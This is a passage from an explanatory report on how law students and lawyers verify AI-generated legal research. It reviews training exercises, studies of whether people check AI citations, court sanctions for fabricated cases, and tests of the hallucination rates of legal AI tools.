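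The memo also omits one of the three elements a shipper must prove: that the carrier received the goods in good condition. Diaz says a missing element feels wrong only to someone who already knows the rule. That is true of someone who reads only the memo, but anyone who also reads the *Elmore & Stahl* opinion can find all three elements listed there.

The student then runs the case and the correct statute through a citator. A clean result for *Elmore & Stahl* would not correct the memo, which misstates what the court decided. Because the case is over sixty years old and concerned a railroad, she can use the citator's list of later decisions to find recent ones from her own federal circuit that apply the rule to trucking companies.

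She therefore checks the jurisdiction and date of the other authorities. The memo cites *Coastal Carriers v. Bayline Shipping*, supposedly a decision of California's intermediate appeals court, as support for a rule that is binding nationwide. Even if the case exists, that court cannot bind the whole country or control a question of federal law. The memo also refers to "our jurisdiction" without naming one.

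So far she has checked only what is in the memo. To find what is missing, she puts it aside and researches the question from scratch, starting with a treatise on carrier liability and an annotated copy of section 14706. Diaz suggests asking what the other side would cite, which here would be decisions holding that the Carmack Amendment displaces state claims over goods damaged in interstate transport. The negligence claim therefore probably fails. An attentive reader could have suspected this without research, because the memo states that the federal rule displaces all other law.

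Reading section 14706 to the end turns up two points that neither the memo nor the key mentions. A carrier can limit its liability to a value that the shipper has agreed to or declared in writing, and it can set a deadline of at least nine months for filing claims. A client who has missed that deadline may recover nothing, even if the corrected memo is otherwise right.

Finally, Diaz asks the student to record the tool and version, the prompts, the main output, the date, the databases used, and which sources she verified and how. The student should also list any sources she did not verify and explain why. If she could not obtain the memo's *Treatise on Freight Liability*, for example, she would say so, and her supervisor would know not to rely on it.

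The exercise has some weaknesses as a measure of skill. Diaz suggests assessing the size of the change in confidence, but a student who drops from 9 to 2 shows a bigger change than one who suspected the memo from the start and drops from 4 to 2. Every authority in the memo is fabricated, misstated or misused, so a student who rejected everything would catch every bad citation without showing that she could recognise a good one. The memo also carries a warning that it contains deliberate errors, although Diaz observes in the notes to another exercise that flawed memos work best when students have not been warned.

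### Three other procedures

Lederman Law Library's *Critically Assessing AI-generated Content* gives students at Queen's University in Ontario five steps: assess the system's limitations, verify the information, compare it with other sources, update it, and address bias. In the verification step, students find the full text of each source to catch fabrications and read it to catch misrepresentations, such as a summary based on a dissent (the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result). They also trace the source's later history, which is called "noting up" in Canada.

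The comparison step is meant to catch authorities the tool missed. A tool may cite several relevant cases but not the leading one, or discuss cases without mentioning that a statute applies. Lederman Law Library therefore tells students to consult additional sources written by people. Independent research is tenth on Diaz's 13-item checklist, between checks on jurisdiction and dates, where a student in a hurry may overlook it.

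The updating step catches a problem that an ordinary lookup can miss. Lexis adds new cases daily, but its legislation can be a week or two behind, according to Lederman Law Library. If a student asks Lexis's AI tool about a statute and then checks the answer on Lexis, both may omit the same recent amendment. The student would need the legislature's website to find it. The final step, on bias, does not directly target any of the three errors, though the extra materials it calls for may reveal missing sources.

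The American Association of Law Libraries (AALL) has written a guide for people without legal training, *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research*. Virginia Courts' page of the same title dates the guide's announcement to June 2026 and lists its advice on writing prompts, protecting personal data and verifying information through trusted sources. Texas State Law Library's notice about the guide, also of the same title (2026), warns that AI tools cannot analyse how the law applies to a reader's situation.

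Verification is most likely to protect a tenant fighting eviction without a lawyer from fabricated cases. She can probably discover that a case does not exist by looking for it in a trusted source. She will find it harder to judge whether a real case supports her argument, and harder still to notice that a later ruling is missing.

Ryan Marcotte (2025), in *AI-Assisted Legal Research*, proposes a research plan called the Five Ps: Prime, Persona, Prompt, Polish and Product. Marcotte, a law librarian at DePaul University in Chicago, works through a question about whether the Stored Communications Act covers emails that an American company holds overseas:

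- **Prime:** the researcher picks out the statute and the important facts.
- **Persona:** she decides whose side the question comes from, here the government's, which suggests looking at Justice Department guidance.
- **Prompt:** she rewrites the question to ask whether American police can compel the company to produce emails stored abroad.
- **Polish:** she takes into account that Congress passed the CLOUD Act in response to a case involving Microsoft, and narrows her research to the wording of that act.
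- **Product:** the tool retrieves the authorities and drafts a memo.

This planning can prevent errors, because a precise question is less likely to bring up irrelevant foreign privacy law. But the example includes no check of the finished memo for fabrications or misrepresentations. The Polish step can add the missing authority, the CLOUD Act, but only if the researcher knows about it or finds it elsewhere.

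The example also shows why she would still need a citator. Marcotte expects the tool to retrieve, among other authorities, a 2016 appeals court decision in Microsoft's favour. The Supreme Court vacated it in 2018, after Congress passed the act. The decision is useful as background, but a researcher who followed only the Five Ps could cite it as current law.

### Librarians in law firms

Law firm librarians often examine a tool before any lawyer uses it. *How Law Librarians Are Taming the AI Landscape* (Barajas, Rodríguez Escribano and Simon, 2026) describes how they test products and question vendors about coverage, data handling and whether the firm can audit the results. They also help draft policies on confidential information and acceptable use, and train lawyers to verify and document their work.

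A librarian testing a tool can look for missing authorities in a way that most users cannot, by asking questions she has already researched. She can include some where a recent decision changed the law and check whether the answer cites it. CALL/ACBD's *AI in Legal Research and Writing Applications* gives Canadian law librarians a scoring system for such assessments. It comes with a spreadsheet and lets users weight the scores, so a firm that cares most about confidentiality could make it count for more.

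Barajas and colleagues say librarians also build "human-in-the-loop checkpoints", but do not describe one. The term could mean that someone other than the author must open every cited case before a brief is filed, which should catch fabrications and some misrepresentations. It could also mean that the author ticks a box marked "AI output verified", which catches nothing unless the author has checked the output.

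Librarians also advise lawyers when not to use AI. Emily Florio's team at the law firm DLA Piper buys and manages more than 200 information resources. In the ABA Journal's *Law librarians are ‘at the forefront’*, she said that generative AI had not replaced any of those resources, and that librarians should show lawyers how much they can still do without it. Leland Sampson writes in *Generative AI & Legal Research* that most law librarians, when asked how they use generative AI for research, say they don't really use it for that. This is his impression, not a survey result.

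AALL's *The AI Reality Gap* (2026), a notice for a webinar with the legal publisher Bloomberg Law, describes librarians who must evaluate tools and verify AI-assisted research, often without clear direction or a formal say in decisions.

### Teaching research without AI first

Some teachers would keep AI out of the legal research classroom, at least at first. In April 2026, Ben Doherty, head of library instruction at the University of Virginia's law library, began a series on "AI refusal" on the RIPS Law Librarian Blog, which an AALL section runs. In the opening post, Doherty invites readers to imagine a legal research classroom without generative AI.

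Thomas (2025), in *Teaching Legal Research in the Generative AI Era*, compares AI summaries to chicken nuggets and worries that law students increasingly read processed law and rarely read the statutes and opinions behind it. A student who has never traced a line of cases herself does not know what a complete search looks like, so she will have trouble noticing when an AI tool's search is incomplete.

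The same problem can continue at work, where Diaz calls it the "disappearing apprentice" problem. If AI does the research that firms used to give new lawyers, those lawyers may never develop the judgment to supervise it. She doesn't refuse AI, but her students spend the first three weeks of the course on traditional research. They finish with an oral presentation, prepared without generative AI, in which they explain how they knew their research was complete. This prepares them well to find missing authorities, because they have to defend their decision to stop searching.

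Judge Arun Subramanian, a federal judge in New York, raised a similar concern in September 2026 in *Hill v. Foundation Media*, after asking a lawyer to explain suspect quotations and a case citation in a brief. He imposed no sanction, but warned that relying too much on AI could stunt young lawyers' development, and suggested that firms consider having people write the first draft. The law firm Duane Morris adds in its commentary on the order, *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), that lawyers need experience to recognise what is missing or overstated in an AI-generated argument. Neither the judge nor the firm cites any measurement of how relying on AI affects young lawyers.

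The opposing view is that graduates will encounter these tools at work whatever their schools do. Tobin and Irwin, in *Do Law School AI Bans Teach The Wrong Lesson?*, criticise Berkeley's law school for banning almost all AI use in coursework unless the professor opts out. They argue that students should first critique an AI-generated analysis in a classroom, where a mistake puts their grade at risk rather than a client's liberty. Berkeley's ban still allows students to use AI for one part of legal research, identifying sources.

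Tobin and Irwin also point out that the lawyers sanctioned for AI fabrications all trained under an AI-free curriculum, so such training doesn't guarantee careful use of AI. But most practicing lawyers had the same training, including those who check their citations, so the sanctions don't show that the training made things worse.

The two sides are closer than talk of refusal and bans suggests. Tobin and Irwin accept AI-free rules for particular assignments, such as a first draft that students are meant to struggle with, but object to making a ban the default. A course can include research without AI as well as criticism of AI output. Researching without AI teaches students what a complete search involves, which helps them notice missing authorities, while criticising AI output gives them practice at finding fabrications and misrepresentations.

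The RIPS Law Librarian Blog's *AI-Integrated LRW Workflow* (2026) introduces AI earlier than Diaz does. Its method for first-year students combines general chatbots with legal RAG tools from the first search to the final document and keeps people in control at critical checkpoints.

### Whether the training has been tested

None of these programmes has published results showing that the people it trains catch more errors. Diaz's students answer questions before and after certain topics, but the syllabus reports no scores. Higher scores would show that students had learned the material, but not that they would find a misrepresented case in a brief due that afternoon.

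An instructor could make the Carmack memo a better test by removing the printed warning, replacing some of the bad citations with good ones, and giving the memo to students who had taken the course and to similar students who had not. Suppose the new version contains 20 checkable statements, six of them wrong. A student who flags five of the six and two of the 14 correct ones has a catch rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 14%. A student who flags everything would catch all six errors but have a false alarm rate of 100%.

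A law librarian would have to score missing authorities separately, by asking students what the memo should have cited. She could also plant a false citation in an ordinary assignment a few weeks later, to see whether students still check for errors when nobody has told them to.

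## Whether people who are told to verify do so

Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, taught a class to verify AI output, set an ordinary assignment, and then compared the students' claims with the sources they cited. Most other evidence on whether people verify comes from asking them, and they may overstate how much they do.

### Alimardani's law assignment

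Alimardani's *Borderline Disaster* (2025) is a study of an elective, Law and Emerging Technologies, in which students wrote a policy submission to government on autonomous vehicles. According to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*, students could use generative AI if they supported its claims with credible sources and reflected on how they had used it.

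In addition to the written warning the students received, Alimardani explained why the technology produces errors, ran five practice sessions and gave feedback, according to a University of Wollongong page on how he taught the subject. He also gave a tenth of the mark for an account of where they had used AI and where they had chosen not to. Students could earn those marks by reporting that the tool had not worked, so they had little reason to hide a failure.

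Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 agreed to let Alimardani study their assignments. He describes the results in LSJ's *The sirens song of GenAI*, an article for Australian lawyers. Entirely invented sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for a claim it did not support. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. In the source, that figure was for "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student used AI to summarise a source on Caterpillar's self-driving trucks, and wrote that they had moved over five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the tonnage but not the period.

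Both citations would pass an existence check. They would also pass a hasty support check, in which the student searches the source for the number and finds it. To catch the error, she would have to read the whole sentence and compare its conditions with her own.

Alimardani found these errors by spending several hours on each assignment, checking every claim against its source. He admits he overlooked several of them at first. A marker with a normal workload would probably miss them too, and the student would never learn about them.

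None of these accounts gives the number of students who used AI or who submitted unverified errors. Alimardani refers to "several students" in LSJ, the university's release quotes him as saying "a considerable number", and the study's abstract has "a notable portion", any of which could mean five students or fifteen. The study is good evidence that training does not guarantee verification, but it gives no failure rate to compare with other classes. Alimardani also describes no comparison group, so untrained students might have done much worse. The 28 participants were volunteers, and students who knew they had skipped the checks had a reason to refuse, so the other 44 assignments may have contained more errors.

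Alimardani suggests that the cause may be "verification drift", in which users start out cautious but gradually come to trust the tool's polished, authoritative writing until checking seems unnecessary. Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the same idea, along with automation bias, to explain why lawyers and people representing themselves cite fake cases in court filings.

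A finished assignment cannot confirm this explanation, because it does not show when the student stopped checking. She may have drifted into checking less, run out of time, never intended to check, or checked carelessly and believed she had done enough. A log of the sources each student opened would help separate these possibilities. Students who drifted should open fewer sources as the work goes on, whereas those who never meant to check would open few from the start.

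In LSJ, Alimardani recommends hands-on training, which his own students had already received. The study's abstract goes further and calls for measures throughout a student's degree.

Some practising lawyers have also filed fake citations after training. National Law Review's *HOLY SANCTIONS!* describes *McCormick v. Texakoma Financial* (June 2026), in which a federal judge in Texas fined and publicly reprimanded Amy Ginsburg over a filing that cited a nonexistent case. She told the court she had attended "numerous" continuing education courses on AI. She blamed a law clerk for the draft and a paralegal for filing the wrong version. The real case she offered as the correct citation did not contain the quotations in her filing.

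### The survey of Indian law students

People may learn to check AI citations after a tool misleads them, whatever their teachers tell them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) report a ten-question online survey of 380 undergraduate law students in India. 160 students said they had come across fabricated citations several times, 140 occasionally and 80 never. The students rated how often they manually check AI citations against legal databases, on a scale up to 5. The average was 4.2 among those who had come across fabrications several times and 2.8 among those who never had.

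A gap of 1.4 points between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the answers in each group varied as widely as a five-point scale allows, the gap would be about five times its standard error (the typical size of a random fluctuation). John and colleagues suggest that students start checking in reaction to fabrications, but acknowledge that their data do not establish this.

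The main difficulty is that students discover fabrications by checking. Suppose two students each receive 40 citations from a chatbot that invents one in 20. One looks up all 40, and the other looks up four. The first has a 60% chance of finding at least two fakes, compared with 1% for the second. The second student also has an 81% chance of finding none, in which case she would tell a survey that she had never encountered a fabricated citation, although on average two of her 40 would be fake. The survey would show a strong link between encountering fabrications and checking even if finding fakes had changed nobody's habits.

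A third factor, such as year of study, could also cause both the encounters with fabrications and the checking. A final-year student has probably used AI more than a first-year, so she has had more chances to encounter a fake case, and she may be more familiar with the databases she needs for checking. The survey was cross-sectional, questioning each student only once, so it cannot show whether the fabrications or the checking came first.

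The scores are also the students' own estimates, and nobody compared them with the students' work. A student who has been misled several times knows she should check, and may give herself a 4 for that reason. Finally, this was a convenience sample, made up of students who were easy to reach and willing to respond, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

A researcher could test the idea by showing a randomly chosen half of a class that a chatbot had just given them a fake case, then counting how many citations every student in the class looked up in later work.

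A few personal accounts give the order of events. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, includes an interview with one who, after receiving fabricated references, began asking the chatbot for a link to each paper and checking that the paper existed. This existence check would not have caught the error about TaxiBots. Another student accepted a wrong answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law and concluded that judging AI output takes knowledge of the field. Students in the study generally reported that they verified AI output, but reported less progress in judging its accuracy.

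John and colleagues want law schools to teach students to look for errors in AI output. They found that 71.1% of the students they surveyed had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. But they do not compare the checking scores of trained and untrained students, so the survey does not show whether trained students check more.

### Interviews with public defenders

Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence, the legal representation of people who cannot afford a lawyer, in the United States. The interviewees wanted human verification to be mandatory and thought legal research and writing in particular needed strict manual checking. But Cheong and colleagues reject the claim that every AI output must be checked by hand, so their position is closer to the ABA's Opinion 512 than to a "verify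 everything" rule.

Most of the interviewees (59%) had never used AI professionally. When they supported verification, they were saying how the work should be done, since they had no experience of checking AI output in their own work.

Interviews are better at revealing the obstacles to verification. One lawyer who takes public defence cases could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database that came with bar membership. The lawyer also considered court orders on disclosing AI use vague and unenforceable. Another participant complained that AI training often dwells on pitfalls and offers little usable practice. Cheong and colleagues also cite caseloads as high as 1,000 clients for some defenders in Louisiana, which leave only a few hours for each client. If a motion cites 12 cases and each takes 15 minutes to read, the reading alone takes three hours. A lawyer with that caseload could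 believe in verification and still not have time to do it.

The interviews cannot show how many public defenders verify, or how often. Cheong and colleagues contacted more than 150 lawyers directly and advertised widely, but few responded, and six of the 17 participants were law professors. After about the tenth participant, new interviews stopped changing the researchers' overall picture of the work. This suggests that they had heard the main themes, but it is little evidence of how common each view is. The researchers also watched participants work through realistic cases, but asked them to identify legal issues and plan a defence. A study of verification would have to give lawyers an AI-drafted motion and record what they looked up.

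### The sworn statement in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*

Courts occasionally compare a lawyer's account of her checking with what she filed. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, submitted two briefs that cited many nonexistent cases. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ordered her to describe in detail how she had drafted them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints much of his April 2026 decision.

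In a sworn statement, Lindsay said that her "typical" process is to manually compare case names, docket numbers and citations with the primary sources in legal databases, and to verify that each authority supports the point she cites it for. She did not swear that she had followed this process for these two briefs, but the judge thought she clearly implied it. He found that claim "obviously false", because a manual check of any of the fabricated citations would have exposed the fabrication instantly.

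Lindsay first attributed the nonexistent cases to typographical errors, misread secondary sources or the limits of database searches. She later said Lexis's AI features might have generated them. She gave no details to support either explanation. The judge concluded that she had used an AI program and failed to check its citations, found that she had acted in bad faith, and fined her $2,500. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) had fined another lawyer the same amount for failing to verify a brief written largely or entirely by AI, and for not being forthcoming when the court asked her about it.

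Lindsay's statement shows that a lawyer can know the right procedure and describe it under oath without having followed it. It does not show how often this happens, because judges rarely ask lawyers how they checked their citations until something has gone wrong. Lindsay also had more reason to overstate her checking than the Indian students, who answered anonymously and faced no penalty.

The judge could contradict her because he counted only citations that were plainly made up. He left out typographical errors and real cases on the right topic whose holdings she had completely mischaracterised. A lawyer who mischaracterises a real case may have read it and misunderstood it, and a court would struggle to prove otherwise. A false claim to have checked that a case supports the argument is therefore much harder to disprove than a false claim to have checked that the case exists.

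### Whether sanctions make lawyers check

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), a paper on how AI affects the checking of work in different fields, argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because sanctions make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. It cites a court's sanctions for fabricated citations and a standing order that requires lawyers to certify their AI use, but neither shows that lawyers do check.

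The claim also depends on what lawyers believe about the risk. In the earlier calculation, a lookup was worth its cost if more than one citation in 500 was fabricated, assuming that the court always notices. If a lawyer expects judges to notice only one fake in ten, that threshold rises to one citation in 50. If she believes that her tool never invents cases, as would happen with verification drift, even a very large fine gives her no reason to look.

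Some lawyers have kept filing false citations after a court challenged or punished them. Two months after Judge Gorenstein first ordered Lindsay to explain herself, she filed an appeal brief with two fabricated citations. The other side identified eight more in a document she filed in October 2025.

Christopher Kachouroff, a lawyer for the businessman Mike Lindell, had already been sanctioned for similar mistakes. In July 2025, Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, fined him and his firm $3,000 over a filing with about 30 defective citations. A federal judge in Wisconsin sanctioned him soon afterwards. In 2026 he filed a brief in Colorado whose first paragraph relied on a federal appeals court decision that did not exist. Colorado Politics' *Mike Lindell's lawyer sanctioned again over flawed case citations* (2026) reports that Judge Wang fined him and his firm another $5,000 in May. Kachouroff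 said that the decision was real but came from a trial court, and denied that this was the same kind of AI error as before. The judge doubted that AI had played no part. A careful check that the decision existed would have shown that he had named the wrong court, whatever caused the mistake.

These two lawyers are a poor guide to the average effect of a sanction, because a lawyer who was fined once and has looked up every citation since does not make the news. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to audit later filings by every sanctioned lawyer and compare them with filings by similar lawyers who were never sanctioned.

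In John and colleagues' survey, at least 34% of the Indian students knew that submitting fake cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings but said they cross-checked AI output only "sometimes". That is the smallest possible overlap between the 81.6% who knew of the risk and the 52.6% who said they checked only sometimes. But a student who checks coursework only sometimes might still check everything before filing in court.

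### Instruction, experience and fear as causes

Of the three, experience of error has the most promising evidence, but it is weak because the survey's pattern could arise even if experiencing errors had no effect on people's habits. The evidence on instruction and sanctions consists mainly of people who failed to check despite them. These cases show that neither training nor a fine is always enough, but either could still make checking much more common, since nobody has counted the people for whom it worked.

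All three pressures probably encourage existence checks more than support checks. A student who discovers a fake case learns to look cases up. An ordinary marker would have missed the misreported TaxiBots claim, so the student who made that error would have learned nothing. Lawyers who read about sanctions mostly read about invented cases, and Judge Gorenstein did not count Lindsay's mischaracterised ones. Diaz's letter-grade penalty covers only hallucinated citations. A lawyer could respond sensibly to all three pressures by confirming that each case exists, without reading it.

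## Trials of AI research tools and of the people using them

A lawyer who checks her citations still needs to know what kinds of error to look for. In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale asked three commercial research tools the same legal questions and analysed the errors in their answers. Law professors in Minnesota and Michigan later had students complete legal assignments, some with AI and some without, and counted the errors in their work.

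### The Stanford study

When legal publishers began selling AI research tools, they said that retrieval had largely solved the problem of invented law. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Between March and May 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) tested these claims on Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers.

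In their preprint, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) divide the 202 questions into four groups. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular court or a change in the law, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disabled employee's difficulty commuting. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

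They scored each answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its sources supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source does not support. This definition covers misrepresentations as well as fabrications. An answer that left out an authority counted only if the omission made it wrong, because they scored partial answers as correct if everything in them was true. They labeled a response "incomplete" if it was a refusal or if it stated the law correctly without citing anything.

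The last column of the table is a calculation from the other three. It leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it rarely gave a full answer. Almost half of its full answers were wrong or badly sourced. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which the researchers tested without access to any legal database. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy.

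These percentages are per answer, so a lawyer can't use them as the error rate per citation in the review formula. An answer with ten true statements and one false one counts as a hallucination, and longer answers have more chances to go wrong. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same rate of errors per word, about 26% of them would have contained an error. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between the two products, though a reviewer would still have to check the extra statements.

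Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not claim that lawyers' everyday questions would produce the same rates. With 202 questions, chance could also move each figure by five to seven percentage points. Scoring the answers also required judgment. When a fourth reviewer scored 48 of them without seeing the first scores, the two sets of scores agreed 85% of the time. If people with legal training and written instructions disagree about one answer in seven, a lawyer working alone will probably misjudge some answers too.

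### How a real, linked case can mislead

The promise of "hallucination-free" citations was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. They think an error accompanied by a real citation may be more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot.

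A reviewer can miss some of these errors even after opening the case and finding the right passage. Westlaw's tool answered that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in things they created in the online game *Second Life*. The opinion contains almost those words, but the judge was describing what the game company had announced. A reviewer who searched the opinion for the key phrase would find it and might stop there.

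In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion does describe the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court went on to strike it down, and a reviewer would have to read as far as the court's decision to find that out.

A citator can mislead the reviewer too. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. *Reynolds* is real, no court had overturned it, and it carried a positive Shepard's symbol. But the answer relied on how *Reynolds* described an older case, *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Reynolds* could therefore pass the existence check, the support check and the citator check. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to run the citator on *Casey* or already know that it was no longer law. The researchers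 ran this question as a trial before the main test, so it is not counted in the 17%.

Other false statements had no citation. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to cases with a red warning flag but kept the sentences based on them. A lawyer who follows the rule "read what you cite" would skip those sentences, so she also has to check where each uncited statement of law came from.

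The most useful check depended partly on the product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, so its users had particular reason to search for better sources. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but misinterpreted them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, and users could have caught many of these by reading the cited cases carefully. The researchers inferred the causes by comparing the answers with the lists of retrieved documents, since the companies did not reveal how the tools worked.

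### Later tests

The figures describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the study for this reason. Even so, in 2026 both UNC Law Library and Williams gave the range of 17% to 33% in the present tense. The 2024 test cannot show whether today's rate is higher or lower.

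A newer test, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* from February 2025, compares four AI tools with a group of lawyers on seven tasks, including summarising documents, marking up contracts and extracting data. The only research task was searching company filings, so the results do not show how often a tool misstates a court decision. LexisNexis entered a product but later withdrew it from these tasks. The published scores may make the industry's tools look better than they are, because a company that expects a poor result has a reason to withdraw.

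One of the four tools was Vincent AI, made by the legal information company vLex. The company's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports that Vincent AI matched or beat the lawyers on four of the five tasks it attempted. Vals AI later produced a separate report on legal research. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) cites that report to qualify the view that retrieval makes legal tools more reliable than general ones.

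Even an up-to-date error rate would not show how hard the errors are to catch, which is one of the gaps Williams identified. Two tools could both be wrong in 17% of answers, one by inventing cases, which a two-minute lookup would expose, and the other by misreading real ones. A hurried reviewer would miss far more of the second tool's errors.

### *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit examined a filing that a lawyer had produced with a legal publisher's AI product. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing the increase in his sentence for his leadership role. A member of his court-appointed lawyer's staff uploaded trial court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. The lawyer, Steven Howe, worked on the draft for six hours and filed it under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which first made the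 judges suspicious.

The brief contained three quotations that do not appear in the three real authorities it cited for them. It also misdescribed two cases. It said that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did cancel an increase, but because of how the trial court had counted participants, which had nothing to do with Farris's appeal. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded that he did.

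Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not verified the draft properly. Checking only that the cited sources existed would have found nothing wrong. He needed to open two cases and one note in the sentencing guidelines, which would probably have taken less than one of the six hours. Improving a draft can feel like reviewing it, even when the person has not checked it.

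The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs. The judges also held that Howe should not have left the supervision of AI-generated work to staff, and that citing real cases did not excuse him.

The opinion cites the Stanford study as evidence that tools from trusted companies can be wrong. But the study did not test CoCounsel's drafting, and the researchers had finished well over a year before Howe filed his main brief, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* dates to 21 October 2025. *Farris* therefore adds evidence that a newer product still produced false quotations and misdescribed holdings, though a single brief can't show how often that happens.

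### The "AI-Powered Lawyering" trial

Tests of a tool's answers do not show how many of its errors a person will catch before the work is finished. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that the important comparison is between lawyers who use AI and similar lawyers who do not. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

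Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer kinds of tool. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and it had no legal database. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI, and graders marked the work without knowing which was which. The six assignments resembled a junior lawyer's work:

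- an email to a client;
- a legal memo for a partner;
- a non-disclosure agreement;
- a motion to consolidate cases;
- a persuasive letter about whether a non-compete clause was enforceable;
- a written analysis of a complaint.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports 127 students. Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* for the version that a journal published in 2026. The two companies whose tools were tested provided free access but no money, according to the University of Michigan's page for the article. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research.

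LawNext reports that o1-preview improved quality by about 10% to 28% on four assignments, and Vincent improved it by 8% to 15%. The improvement was mostly in litigation-related work. Productivity rose on five of the six assignments. The 2025 working paper of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports significant productivity gains of 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview, while the journal version reports 50% to 130% for the tools together.

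A percentage gain in productivity is larger than the percentage of time it saves. If productivity means quality of work per hour and the quality stays the same, a student who is 50% more productive finishes in two-thirds of the time, and one who is 130% more productive finishes in a little under half.

vLex quotes the working paper's count of hallucinations in the submitted work: three with Vincent, four without AI and 11 with o1-preview. vLex's headline says that Vincent produced fewer hallucinations than humans, but a difference between three and four is no evidence of that. Even the difference between four and 11 is less firm than it looks. If students were equally likely to submit a hallucination with o1-preview as without AI, and each one occurred independently, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time.

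The hallucination counts are low relative to the number of assignments. If all 127 students completed their work, each condition had 254 assignments, so even o1-preview left fewer than one hallucination per 20 assignments. Some assignments gave little room for hallucinations, since a non-disclosure agreement does not normally cite cases. The totals also include only the errors that the researchers found. Alimardani spent hours on each of his students' assignments and still missed some errors at first.

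The trial cannot show how well the students checked Vincent's output. It is unclear from the journal abstract whether anyone told them to verify it or gave them time to do so, though Law360 reports that they received training on the AI models first. Vincent may have produced few false statements, or many that its links made easy to find and remove. A law firm choosing a tool might not care which explanation is right, but one deciding how much review to require would. To find out, the researchers would need to compare Vincent's output with what each student submitted and measure the share of errors the student caught.

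The o1-preview results are awkward for a supervisor because the students who used it submitted some of the best analysis and the most hallucinations. The researchers also reviewed the work knowing which students had used AI, and thought the AI-assisted writing was generally more polished and largely free of typos. A partner who checks citations when the writing is sloppy would have less reason to check this work.

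### Using AI as an editor

In a trial released in April 2026, Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota tested having people write first and use AI only at the end. This might seem safer, since the lawyer has already read the sources. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 second- and third-year students completed four tasks in sequence. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and the other used it only to edit at the end.

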